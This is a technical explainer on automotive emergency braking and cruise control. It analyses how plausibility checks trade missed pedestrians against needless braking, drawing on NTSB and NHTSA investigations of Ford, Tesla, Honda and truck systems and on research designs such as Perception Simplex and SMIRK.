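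Alert drivers could probably have avoided both crashes, or at least started to brake or steer. But the rule and the driver's inattention are related risks. Ford relied on drivers to respond to the stationary vehicles its cruise control ignored, while the hands-free system made it easier for them to stop paying attention. Uber had similarly relied on its operator.

The NTSB asked Ford to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to restrict speeding. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on maximum speeds for such systems, based on what they can do. It did not recommend removing the cruise control rule. Hands-free BlueCruise works up to 80 mph, well above the speed at which its cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles. Lowering the hands-free limit would close this gap without causing more false braking, but the system would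 be slower or less convenient for drivers.

Some test organisations now check for the same weakness. Euro NCAP began rating cruise control in 2024, and its tests include approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). When Ford built the two cars, Euro NCAP tested emergency braking for stopped vehicles only up to 80 km/h (50 mph), and the American tests went only up to 25 mph. The Mach-E did well in these tests, but the results were a poor guide to how it would behave at 75 mph in the dark.

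### How much late braking could have helped

The NTSB estimated what emergency braking could have achieved in San Antonio. Assuming the same 1 g and 0.2-second build-up, a car at 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet (45 metres) from a stopped vehicle to avoid it. A car at 74 mph that started braking at that distance would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in such a rear-end collision falls from about 76 per cent at 74 mph to less than 1 per cent at 39 mph.

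This is a strong argument for braking even when the car can no longer avoid a crash. But it doesn't estimate what would have happened if Ford had removed one of its rules, because the car would have had to recognise the Honda about 1.4 seconds before impact. In Philadelphia, the log shows no vehicle ahead at that moment. FMVSS 127 would not guarantee the reduction to 39 mph either, since above 62 mph it only requires the brakes to activate.

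### The NHTSA investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024. On 17 January 2025, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA25001) covering about 129,000 Mach-Es from the 2021 to 2024 model years. The agency planned to test vehicles and to study whether drivers can respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits.

By then, NHTSA had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, covering the Mach-E and other Fords with similar systems. These are not counts of failures to brake for stopped vehicles. Apart from the two fatal crashes, the agency found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved other models with hands-on automatic steering.

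In the reports without a crash, drivers repeatedly complained that the cruise control failed to respond to stopped or slow vehicles. Some said they had to brake hard themselves. In other cases the car's separate collision avoidance system intervened, so the car had detected the vehicle well enough for that system to respond after the cruise control had not. The speed rule would produce this result with a stationary vehicle, but it could also happen if the sensors detected the vehicle reliably only at close range. The vehicles' speeds would help to distinguish the two explanations, but NHTSA did not publish them.

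## Complaints, recalls and investigations from vehicles in use

NHTSA is investigating Fords that failed to slow for stopped vehicles. It has also investigated Teslas, Hondas, Volkswagens and heavy trucks that drivers say brake for no reason. Each investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA may upgrade to an engineering analysis. The agency can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect.

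### Tesla: thousands of reports and no known collisions

NHTSA opened an investigation of phantom braking in the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y in February 2022 and closed it in June 2026 without action against the company. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had received 25,731 reports. Excluding duplicates, there were about 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The agency identified no collisions.

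The reports concern Tesla's adaptive cruise control, including its use within Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, not its automatic emergency braking. At highway speed, the car typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, although the driver could see no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

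NHTSA concluded that the braking did not shorten the gap to the following vehicle enough to cause a collision. Whether that holds depends on how closely the vehicle follows. If a Tesla loses 15 mph evenly over two seconds, a driver behind who doesn't react gets 6.7 metres closer in that time. At 70 mph, a driver who keeps a two-second gap starts 63 metres back and has plenty of time. A driver only half a second behind starts 16 metres back and has about 1.3 seconds left before hitting the Tesla once those two seconds have passed.

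The absence of collisions also affects the earlier break-even calculation, which used invented figures. If 25,900 independent brakings caused no collision, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than about one in 8,600 such brakings causes one. The worked example assumed a rate of one in 500, and then one in 5,000. At one in 8,600, missing a pedestrian would be 43,000 times as harmful as a needless braking in the car with an attentive driver. The example rule would be only just worth having, because its break-even ratio was 49,500. In a driverless car, a miss would be 430,000 times as harmful as a needless braking, and the rule would do far more harm than good.

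This estimate is rough because the other inputs are still invented, one report may describe many braking events, and a driver hit from behind may tell only the police or an insurer. It applies only to cruise control braking that a driver can override, not to full emergency stops.

NHTSA found that Tesla's data partly matched the company's mid-2021 switch from combined radar and camera data to cameras alone. The radar may have shown that the road was clear when the camera software mistook a shadow for an obstacle. If so, removing the radar also removed a check that the two sensors agreed. But the switch may also have involved other software changes, and NHTSA does not attribute the braking to the loss of any particular check.

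In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates to address unexpected deceleration. Incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have contributed to the decline, but press coverage had also faded by then. NHTSA does not describe what Tesla changed. If the new software needs stronger evidence before it brakes, it may also respond later to real vehicles, and the agency gives no measurement of such delays in its closing document. NHTSA also states there that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

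### Trucks that brake near bridges

NHTSA began investigating AEB on Freightliner Cascadia trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints, none of which alleged a crash. Trucking Dive reported that some drivers described sudden braking near bridges and overhead signs. Radar has trouble distinguishing these objects from stopped vehicles. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported that some of the trucks came to a complete stop in their lane.

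When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in October 2025, it had 347 reports for about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks, according to its *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025). Of the reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death, although the same document lists zero people killed and does not explain the discrepancy. Three of the crash reports came from complaints to NHTSA and the other 21 from the manufacturer, Daimler Truck North America, so a search of public complaints would have missed most of them. Daimler said that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph.

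The trucks used four AEB systems. Three were versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance and had similar failure rates, while the fourth, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower claim rate on the same models and model years. This is good evidence that a system's design affects how often it brakes needlessly, although the trucks may have belonged to different fleets and driven different routes.

NHTSA's document does not show that OnGuard is safer. OnGuard may be better at distinguishing bridges from vehicles, or it may just require more evidence before it brakes, which would make it miss more stopped vehicles. Telling which is true would require figures on how often each system failed to brake for a real hazard, and the document does not include them.

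In its latest request to Daimler, sent in April, NHTSA asked for the system's braking thresholds, its response to false targets, its tolerances for sensor alignment, and requirements such as the false positive rate and the receiver operating characteristic curve (*Information Request ID EA25006-01*, 2026). This curve plots the share of real hazards a system detects against its rate of false alarms as engineers vary the threshold, so it would show how many detections Daimler gave up to avoid needless braking. However, none of the letter's 16 numbered requests is for reports of trucks that failed to brake. The investigation was still active in November 2026, according to Land Line.

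### Honda, Volkswagen and the trouble with comparing counts

*NHTSA Investigates 1.7 Million Hondas for Random Braking* (Automotive Fleet, 2022) reported that NHTSA had 278 complaints when it opened its investigation of 1.7 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords in February 2022. By April 2024, when NHTSA upgraded the investigation and added newer model years, it had 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury.

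NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) gives totals of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents, including reports from other sources. At least 46 of the alleged injury incidents therefore involved no crash, perhaps because the braking itself threw people against their seat belts. If so, the worked example was wrong to assume that needless braking causes harm only through rear-end collisions.

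Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. The owners and the dealers may both be right, because dealers look for a broken part or a stored fault code, and there may be neither if the software is applying its thresholds as Honda designed them.

NHTSA asked Honda for more data in July 2024 (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA24002-01*, 2024). In January 2025, the agency upgraded a separate investigation of 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). It had done the same a month earlier with its investigation of the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas, which involved one alleged crash and four reports of injury (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2024, a copy of the agency's notice on a consumer website).

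| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 |
| Freightliner and Western Star | 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 101,066 | 187 | 1.9 | 1 |

The Teslas produced about 27 times as many reports per vehicle as the trucks, but no known crashes. This does not prove that needless braking is more dangerous in a truck. The Tesla investigation covered cruise control, while the others covered emergency braking, which can be much more forceful. Truck drivers may also rarely report incidents that don't end in a crash, which would raise the share of crashes among their reports.

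A single complaint can also cover many events. *NHTSA Complaint #11530075*, copied on VehicleFlaws, comes from an operator of more than 700 trucks. The operator described "excessive amounts" of false emergency braking and distance warnings, but this counts as one complaint, just as it would if a car owner reported needless braking on a single trip.

### Real objects in the wrong place

Vehicles sometimes brake needlessly for real objects that are not in their path. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11485792*, the driver of a 2020 Freightliner describes half a second of hard braking for a vehicle stopped in a paved turnout beside a slight bend. The detection was correct, but the software seems to have placed the stopped vehicle in the truck's path.

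In November 2026, the truck maker Paccar was recalling more than 6,000 Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks from the 2027 model year for a similar error. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the radar software fails to save its settings and returns to a default mounting position farther to the left than the actual one. It may then treat stationary or slow objects in the left lane as relevant and brake for them.

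Paccar estimates that the fault affects 0.1 per cent of the recalled trucks, or about six. It had already received eight warranty claims, so the estimate may include few trucks whose owners had not already complained. Nobody had reported an injury.

A sideways shift alone does not explain the braking. If the software believes the radar is half a metre too far left, it also places every object half a metre too far left, which moves objects in the left lane away from the truck's path. An error in the assumed angle would explain it better. A radar mounted on the left might point slightly to the right, and if the default includes that angle, the software would shift every object to the right by:

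> sideways error = distance × tan(angle error)

At 100 metres, a 1-degree error shifts an object by 1.7 metres and a 2-degree error shifts it by 3.5 metres, almost the full width of a 3.7-metre lane. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of the left lane is 0.9 metres from the truck's lane, so with a 1-degree error the software places part of the car in the truck's lane whenever the car is more than about 52 metres away.

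The same error would make objects in the truck's lane appear outside it. With an error of 2 degrees, a car stopped 100 metres ahead would appear to be in the lane to the right, and a position check would reject it. The shift shrinks as the truck approaches, so the software would eventually place the car correctly. But at 65 mph (105 km/h), the truck takes 1.7 seconds to get from 100 to 50 metres, and at 50 metres the car would still appear half out of the lane. The recall concerns only needless braking, and Land Line mentions no truck that braked too late. But if the fault does involve an angle, it could cause late braking as well as needless braking.

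A position check therefore depends on accurate calibration. Paccar's remedy is a software update for the radar. If the update restores the correct settings, it should, unlike a stricter threshold, reduce needless braking without making the truck reject more real obstacles.

Software can also locate a pedestrian correctly but wrongly predict where the person will go. Since July 2026, every newly registered car in the European Union has needed emergency braking that responds to pedestrians and cyclists. Auto.cz's *Všechna nová auta musí nově hlídat chodce. Často zbytečně zašlápnou brzdu* describes violent stops at around 15 km/h for people who walked briskly towards the road but did not intend to step into it. The Czech motoring journalists say they have experienced this in cheap and expensive cars from Chinese, German and Japanese makers, and they blame manufacturers for making the systems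 too sensitive to pass approval tests.

The journalists give no counts, and they cannot know why the manufacturers chose their settings. But if their account is right, stricter checks on size or shape would not prevent these stops, because the pedestrians are real. Requiring more frames before braking might prevent some of them, but it would also delay the response to people who do step out.

Land Line reports that a study by Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, found that driverless cars also stop abruptly for no reason, but does not say how often. Cummings is especially worried about driverless trucks doing the same. Most of the Tesla drivers who complained ended the braking by pressing the accelerator. A driverless vehicle has nobody to do this, so a needless slowdown may last longer and give the vehicle behind less chance to avoid a collision.

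### Why complaints show one error better than the other

A driver notices at once when the car brakes hard on an empty road. But if the car rejects a correct detection of a pedestrian, an attentive driver brakes anyway and never learns that the software would have done nothing. Even if the car hits the pedestrian, the rejection may remain unknown without the car's logs.

Publicity also makes needless braking more visible. Complaints to NHTSA about the Teslas rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by 16 February 2022, and the agency notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of its investigation and press coverage. (The document opening the investigation gives the February total as 354.) In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11690703*, the owner of a 2024 Honda CR-V objects that the dealer denied the problem "despite 1000s of online complaints and NHTSA safety investigation".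 Such complaints may be accurate, but their number can rise because more drivers have learned where to complain, even if no more cars are braking needlessly.

The worked example shows how this could mislead a manufacturer. With the rule in place, cars brake needlessly 10,000 times per billion kilometres and reject 20 pedestrians. Suppose that drivers report one needless braking in 100 and brake in time for 18 of the 20 pedestrians. The manufacturer then receives 100 complaints and may hear of two crashes. Now suppose that an update halves the needless brakings but doubles the rejections:

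| Per billion kilometres | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Needless brakings | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Complaints about them | 100 | 50 |
| Pedestrians rejected | 20 | 40 |
| Resulting crashes | 2 | 4 |

The update prevents only 250 needless brakings for each additional pedestrian rejected, far fewer than the 2,500 needed to justify the change even in a car with an attentive driver. It still looks like a success because complaints fall by half. The two extra crashes would be hard to notice, because when the average is two, chance produces four or more about one time in seven.

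The difference could eventually become detectable in a large fleet. If 695,000 cars each drive 15,000 kilometres a year, they cover about 10 billion kilometres, so the update would raise the annual number of these crashes from about 21 to 42. The manufacturer could detect that increase only if it logged these crashes separately from others in which a car hits a pedestrian.

Drivers do sometimes report the opposite error, mostly with cruise control, because they expect it to slow down and can see when it doesn't. The BlueCruise complaints are examples. VehicleFlaws' *2024 FREIGHTLINER CASCADIA Forward Collision Avoidance Automatic Emergency Braking Problems* includes another, from a driver whose truck sometimes slows for stopped traffic and sometimes continues at its set speed "toward a detected stopped vehicle". If the truck's display showed that vehicle, the software had detected it and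 then failed to act, which would be suppression, but the complaint does not establish this. Emergency braking gives drivers even less evidence of suppression, since it normally acts only after an attentive driver would have braked.

Crash statistics do not depend on what drivers notice. Cicchino, for example, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without AEB, whether or not anyone blamed the software. But such a comparison measures only the net effect of the whole system. If AEB halves a type of crash, police reports do not show how many of the remaining crashes followed a false rejection.

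## Ways to check detections without discarding correct ones

Designers can loosen a plausibility rule, keep an object that breaks it under another label, or have the vehicle brake gently while the software gathers evidence. These options are less simple than deleting the detection, but they reject fewer correct detections of people. The drawback is that they let more false detections through or use up some of the distance available for braking.

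### Limits wide enough for everyone

A size limit should start from the shortest and tallest people a car may meet, then allow for measurement error. Suppose designers want to accept anyone from a toddler of 0.7 metres to an adult of 2.1 metres, and the software's estimate of the car's pitch may be wrong by half a degree. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, the earlier height formula gives these limits:

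| Distance | Minimum estimated height | Maximum estimated height |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.63 m | 2.38 m |
| 40 m | 0.57 m | 2.74 m |
| 100 m | 0.44 m | 5.02 m |

A child 0.95 metres tall now passes the check at every distance, whether the car's nose is tilted up or down. However, more false detections also pass. A figure 4.25 metres tall on a billboard passes at 100 metres, and the check rejects it only once the car is within about 87 metres. This delay matters little at 50 km/h, because the car doesn't need to brake until much later.

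Size limits also have to allow for posture and equipment. Someone who has fallen may be only 0.3 metres high, and a person pushing a bicycle is much longer than a person walking. Limits wide enough to cover these cases will remove few false detections near the car, so designers will also need other evidence, such as lidar points.

### A child below the minimum height

If designers keep a minimum of 1.0 metre for pedestrians, the software can relabel a 0.95-metre "pedestrian" as an "unknown obstacle" instead of deleting it. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) supports relabelling. Its safety requirement is that a detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The box does not need the right class, because the car should avoid hitting objects of any class.

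Relabelling works only if the rest of the software responds properly to unknown objects, as Uber's software and Autoware's map filter show. If a detected child is relabelled as unknown, the software needs to keep the child's movement history and exempt the detection from stricter filters. Relabelling also keeps false detections. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a detector could meet their requirement by placing every box directly in front of the car, so that the car would never move. They therefore use the requirement alongside ordinary accuracy measures.

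Another option is a graded response, in which weak evidence triggers a warning or light braking and stronger evidence triggers hard braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when the child steps out from between parked cars and stops 20 metres ahead. Full braking is 8 m/s² and takes effect at once. A relabelled object has to persist for another 0.3 seconds before the car brakes. In the graded design, the car brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second, then brakes fully if the evidence has strengthened.

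| Treatment of the detection | Real child | Ghost that vanishes after 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at once | Car stops after 12 m | Short burst of hard braking |
| Deleted | Car hits the child at 50 km/h | No braking |
| Relabelled | Car stops after 16 m | No braking |
| Graded, evidence becomes stronger | Car stops after 17 m | Brief light braking |
| Graded, evidence stays weak | Car hits the child at 38 km/h | Brief light braking |

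The delays matter more if the child appears only 15 metres ahead. The car would still stop in time if it accepted the detection at once, but it would hit the child at 16 km/h after relabelling and at 21 km/h with a graded response.

The last row of the table shows a pitfall in the graded design. The child will still be 0.95 metres tall half a second later, so repeating the size check can't strengthen the evidence. The software has to accept other evidence as confirmation, such as lidar points in the same place or the object still being detected over several frames.

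Light braking can also annoy drivers if ghost detections are common, as the complaints about Tesla's cruise control show. But braking at 2 m/s² for half a second slows the car by less than 4 km/h, whereas the Teslas in those complaints typically slowed by 16 to 32 km/h.

### Waiting only while there is time

A confirmation rule does no harm if it finishes before the car has to brake. The time available is:

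> time to spare = (distance to the object − stopping distance) ÷ speed

At 50 km/h, with a stopping distance of 12 metres, the car has 2.0 seconds before it must brake for a pedestrian 40 metres away, 0.6 seconds at 20 metres and 0.2 seconds at 15 metres. The software could require ten detections at 40 metres but act on the first one at 15 metres. Uber's software did the reverse, pausing for one second only when the car already needed to brake hard.

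Ceccarelli and Montecchi provide some support for varying the strictness. They scored objects by distance, time to collision and whether their path would cross the car's. When they removed the least relevant objects from one detector's output, the average gap between the planned and ideal paths fell from 79.0 to 43.8. With another detector, it barely changed, from 4.10 to 4.08. They tested only ten 20-second recordings, and keeping every potentially dangerous object did not improve the average path. They suggest lowering the confidence threshold gradually as the danger rises, but have not tested this.

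This approach applies its weakest check to ghosts that appear close to the car, which cause the hardest braking. Before adopting it, engineers would need to know how many of their ghosts first appear at close range. The relevance score can also be wrong. If the detector misjudges a pedestrian's speed or direction, the software may treat someone about to cross as irrelevant.

### A separate channel for obstacles

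Relabelling and graded braking help only if the detector has found the child. A separate channel that checks for any solid obstacle can also find a child the detector missed. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds such a channel to Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu.

The channel compares lidar points from neighbouring beams, starting with the lowest. On a flat road, a line from one point to the next is almost level, but it rises sharply where a beam hits something upright. If the angle changes by more than 10 degrees, the channel marks an obstacle. It then checks whether Apollo's list of objects covers that obstacle. If it doesn't, and the car could hit the obstacle within the time it needs to stop, the channel applies the brakes.

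Because the method is simple geometry and not a neural network, Bansal and colleagues could calculate when it must detect an obstacle. They then proved that the car avoids stationary obstacles of a chosen minimum height if it stays below this speed:

> safe speed = √((a × L)² + 2 × a × D) − a × L

Here *a* is the braking deceleration, *L* is the delay before braking, and *D* is the distance at which the lidar is certain to detect the obstacle, minus a safety margin. In their simulation, with a minimum height of 0.75 metres and braking at 7.5 m/s², the safe speed was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). This implies a *D* of about 21 metres.

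A 0.95-metre child is tall enough for this guarantee but may be too narrow. The simulated lidar takes a reading every degree, so its beams are 37 centimetres apart at 21 metres, and a child 30 centimetres wide could stand between two of them. A beam is certain to hit that child only within about 17 metres, which lowers the safe speed to 57 km/h. The researchers also used recorded data from a much finer lidar, with beams 5 centimetres apart at 21 metres.

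The guarantee has other conditions:

- The obstacle must be stationary or moving away. The car would also brake for a child running into the road, but might not stop in time.
- Every beam that hits something solid must return a measurable signal. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The simulated lidar would have a range of 10 metres in haze, for a safe speed of about 44 km/h. In dense fog its range would be 1 metre, shorter than the 3.9 metres to its nearest point on the road, so the guarantee would no longer hold.
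- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle, because the method needs a piece of road for comparison.
- The delay must be as short as assumed. The simulation used 0.01 seconds, although the obstacle detection alone took up to 0.038 seconds in the researchers' own measurements. If the sensor, software and brakes together took 0.3 seconds, the safe speed would be 56 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detection method on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 163 as missed. The researchers checked these by hand and concluded that the method had found them all. In 153 cases the label was too large or out of place, and in the other 10 the method had split one vehicle into several boxes. This is encouraging, but the count of zero misses depends on the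 researchers' own judgement, and many of the 7,565 obstacles are the same object in successive frames.

In simulations with a vehicle deleted from Apollo's list, the results below the safe speed were the same as when the car braked from the start of the run.

The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The full method then filters noise and groups the points, partly to reduce false positives. The filter could discard a correctly detected child, so engineers would have to measure the safety channel's false rejection rate as well.

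The channel also defers to Apollo whenever Apollo has the object on its list, even if Apollo then drives into it. Uber's software kept Elaine Herzberg on its list until the impact, so this design would probably not have intervened in Tempe. It could brake for a child whom a plausibility check has removed from the list, but only if it uses the list produced after the check. If it used the detector's original output, it would treat the child as detected and not brake.

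### SMIRK and the unfamiliar construction worker

Some checks reject an object because it looks different from the training data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that has such a check and runs only in a simulator. Its developers published the code with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. SMIRK's use is limited to daytime driving on rural roads at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

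When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector compresses the picture of the pedestrian into a much smaller set of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. The detector was trained on the training pictures, so it tends to rebuild similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, SMIRK doesn't brake. Otherwise, SMIRK checks the detection against a set of plausibility rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly.

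The developers tested the neural network and the anomaly detector on simulated images of a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids. None of these had appeared in training. Within 80 metres, the anomaly detector cut false positives from 330 to 23 and removed every box around a cube or pyramid. But it also cut correct detections from 151,976 to 149,214, a false rejection rate of 1.8 per cent. The losses differed greatly between the three people:

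| Simulated person | Correct detections before the check | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,495 | 13 | 0.02% |
| Child | 63,408 | 203 | 0.3% |
| Construction worker | 67,555 | 2,546 | 3.8% |

All the rejections happened within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to react. If the three people appeared equally often at that range, the check rejected about 9 per cent of the construction worker's detections.

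None of the three people appeared in the training pictures, so their absence does not explain this difference. The worker's clothing may have looked less like the clothing in those pictures, which showed a woman in business casual, a man in casual clothes and a man in business clothes. Real cars have also failed to stop for dummies in reflective workwear, though testers don't know whether a similar check was responsible.

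The anomaly detector raised the share of pedestrians SMIRK missed within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent. This still counts as a pass because the safety case allows up to 7 per cent. Another requirement is that in 99 per cent of five-frame sequences, SMIRK must not miss a pedestrian more than once. With the anomaly detector, it did so in 2.3 per cent of sequences, more than twice the permitted 1 per cent. The results table lists this as a pass too, because it uses a limit of 3 per cent.

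SMIRK's policy of "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" makes each rejection more serious, because SMIRK never accepts an object it has rejected once. This prevents a rejected traffic cone from triggering the brakes in a later frame. But if the check rejects a real pedestrian in the first frame, SMIRK won't brake even if the next frame, a tenth of a second later, looks normal.

SMIRK braked in all 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, though in two of them it still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 to 20 metres away. It also passed when the developers repeated the scenarios with slightly different settings. Only four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker, or eight runs including repeats. If the check rejected the worker 9 per cent of the time, all eight runs would still succeed almost half the time.

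SMIRK's developers judged that a driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract needless braking. That supports a strict check in a car with an attentive driver, but not in a driverless one. Since the radar has already found something in the car's path, a safer design might relabel an anomalous object instead of rejecting it. SMIRK is not meant to brake for obstacles other than pedestrians, so another system in the car would have to handle the relabelled worker.

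### Learning from rejected detections

If the software logs every detection that a check rejects, engineers can compare each one with what happened next. A rejection was probably wrong if a size check rejected an adult at 40 metres but accepted the same adult at 26 metres, or if the driver braked hard for the rejected object. Tesla used a similar comparison with drivers' behaviour to build its list of harmless objects. A manufacturer can also run a new check for some months in a mode that only logs what it would have rejected.

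Reviewers of the log would have to look at about 49,500 rejections to find one pedestrian in the example with 990 rejected ghosts and 0.02 rejected pedestrians per million kilometres. Starting with cases in which the driver braked or another sensor found something would shorten the search, but it would overlook a child at the kerb whom the check always rejected and for whom nobody needed to brake. Reviewers should therefore also examine a random sample of rejections, with the camera images.

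The safety standard ISO 21448 supports this kind of review. It deals with hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its design or performance isn't good enough. ISO describes the 2022 edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, as an argument framework with guidance on measures. Its clause on the operation phase covers what to observe and how to evaluate and resolve problems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that the standard explicitly calls for these activities for emergency-intervention functions. The 2019 edition had an annex with an example of how to set and validate an acceptable false alarm rate for AEB.

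ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the existing standards to AI in road vehicles. It includes monitoring the AI's behaviour while the vehicle is in use, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). It also recommends deriving safety requirements partly from weaknesses found in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor whose logged alarms help engineers correct either the AI or the rules. Correcting the rules is essential because, when a size check rejects the detection of a child, the error may be in the size limit rather than the detector.

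These standards leave manufacturers to decide how to weigh missed pedestrians against needless braking. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component.

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, sets criteria for judging a safety case. It requires some specific items, such as a log of hazards, but no particular design process. UL revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking in the second edition, published in March 2022.

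### A test plan for false rejections

SMIRK's results show why a test should report each group separately. A plan could start with these eight:

- children under 1.0 metre
- children between 1.0 and 1.3 metres
- adults over 1.9 metres
- people using wheelchairs, walking frames or crutches
- people pushing prams or bicycles
- people crouching or lying on the road
- people in reflective workwear
- people partly hidden by parked cars

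Each group should include recordings made in darkness and rain, on slopes, and with a heavy load in the boot.

Before testing the check, engineers should use a list such as Hoss's to write down what counts as a correct detection. They should count one person in one place as one trial, however many frames the recording contains. SMIRK's more than 200,000 test images, for example, show only three people. The engineers replay each recording through the detector and keep the cases in which it finds the person correctly, since a miss can't show whether the check rejects correct detections. They then switch the check on and count a person as rejected if it delays the detection until no spare time remains.

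The formula for track tests without a failure also gives the number of people needed to exclude a false rejection rate with 95 per cent confidence:

| False rejection rate to exclude | People needed, with no rejections |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The break-even false rejection rate determines which row applies. For the driverless car where a miss was 25,000 times as harmful as braking needlessly, the example rule's break-even rate was about 2 per cent. If each group has the same ratio of ghosts to pedestrians, the engineers need 149 people per group. If a miss is 250,000 times as harmful, the break-even rate is 0.2 per cent and they need 1,497 people per group.

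Testing eight groups gives a bad check more chances to pass by luck. If the true rejection rate were 1 per cent in every group, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one group of 299 people showed no rejections. To keep that risk at 5 per cent, the engineers need 505 people in each group, or 4,040 in total. This is feasible with recordings, but 4,040 track runs with dummies would be slow and expensive.

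A good check may also fail the test by chance. If its actual false rejection rate is 0.1 per cent, it will still reject at least one of 299 people about a quarter of the time. The engineers can allow for this by planning a larger test from the start. With 473 people in a group, they can accept one rejection and still rule out a false rejection rate of 1 per cent, if they test only that group. If they change the check after seeing whom it rejected, they need new people for the next test, because they have fitted the changed check to the old ones.
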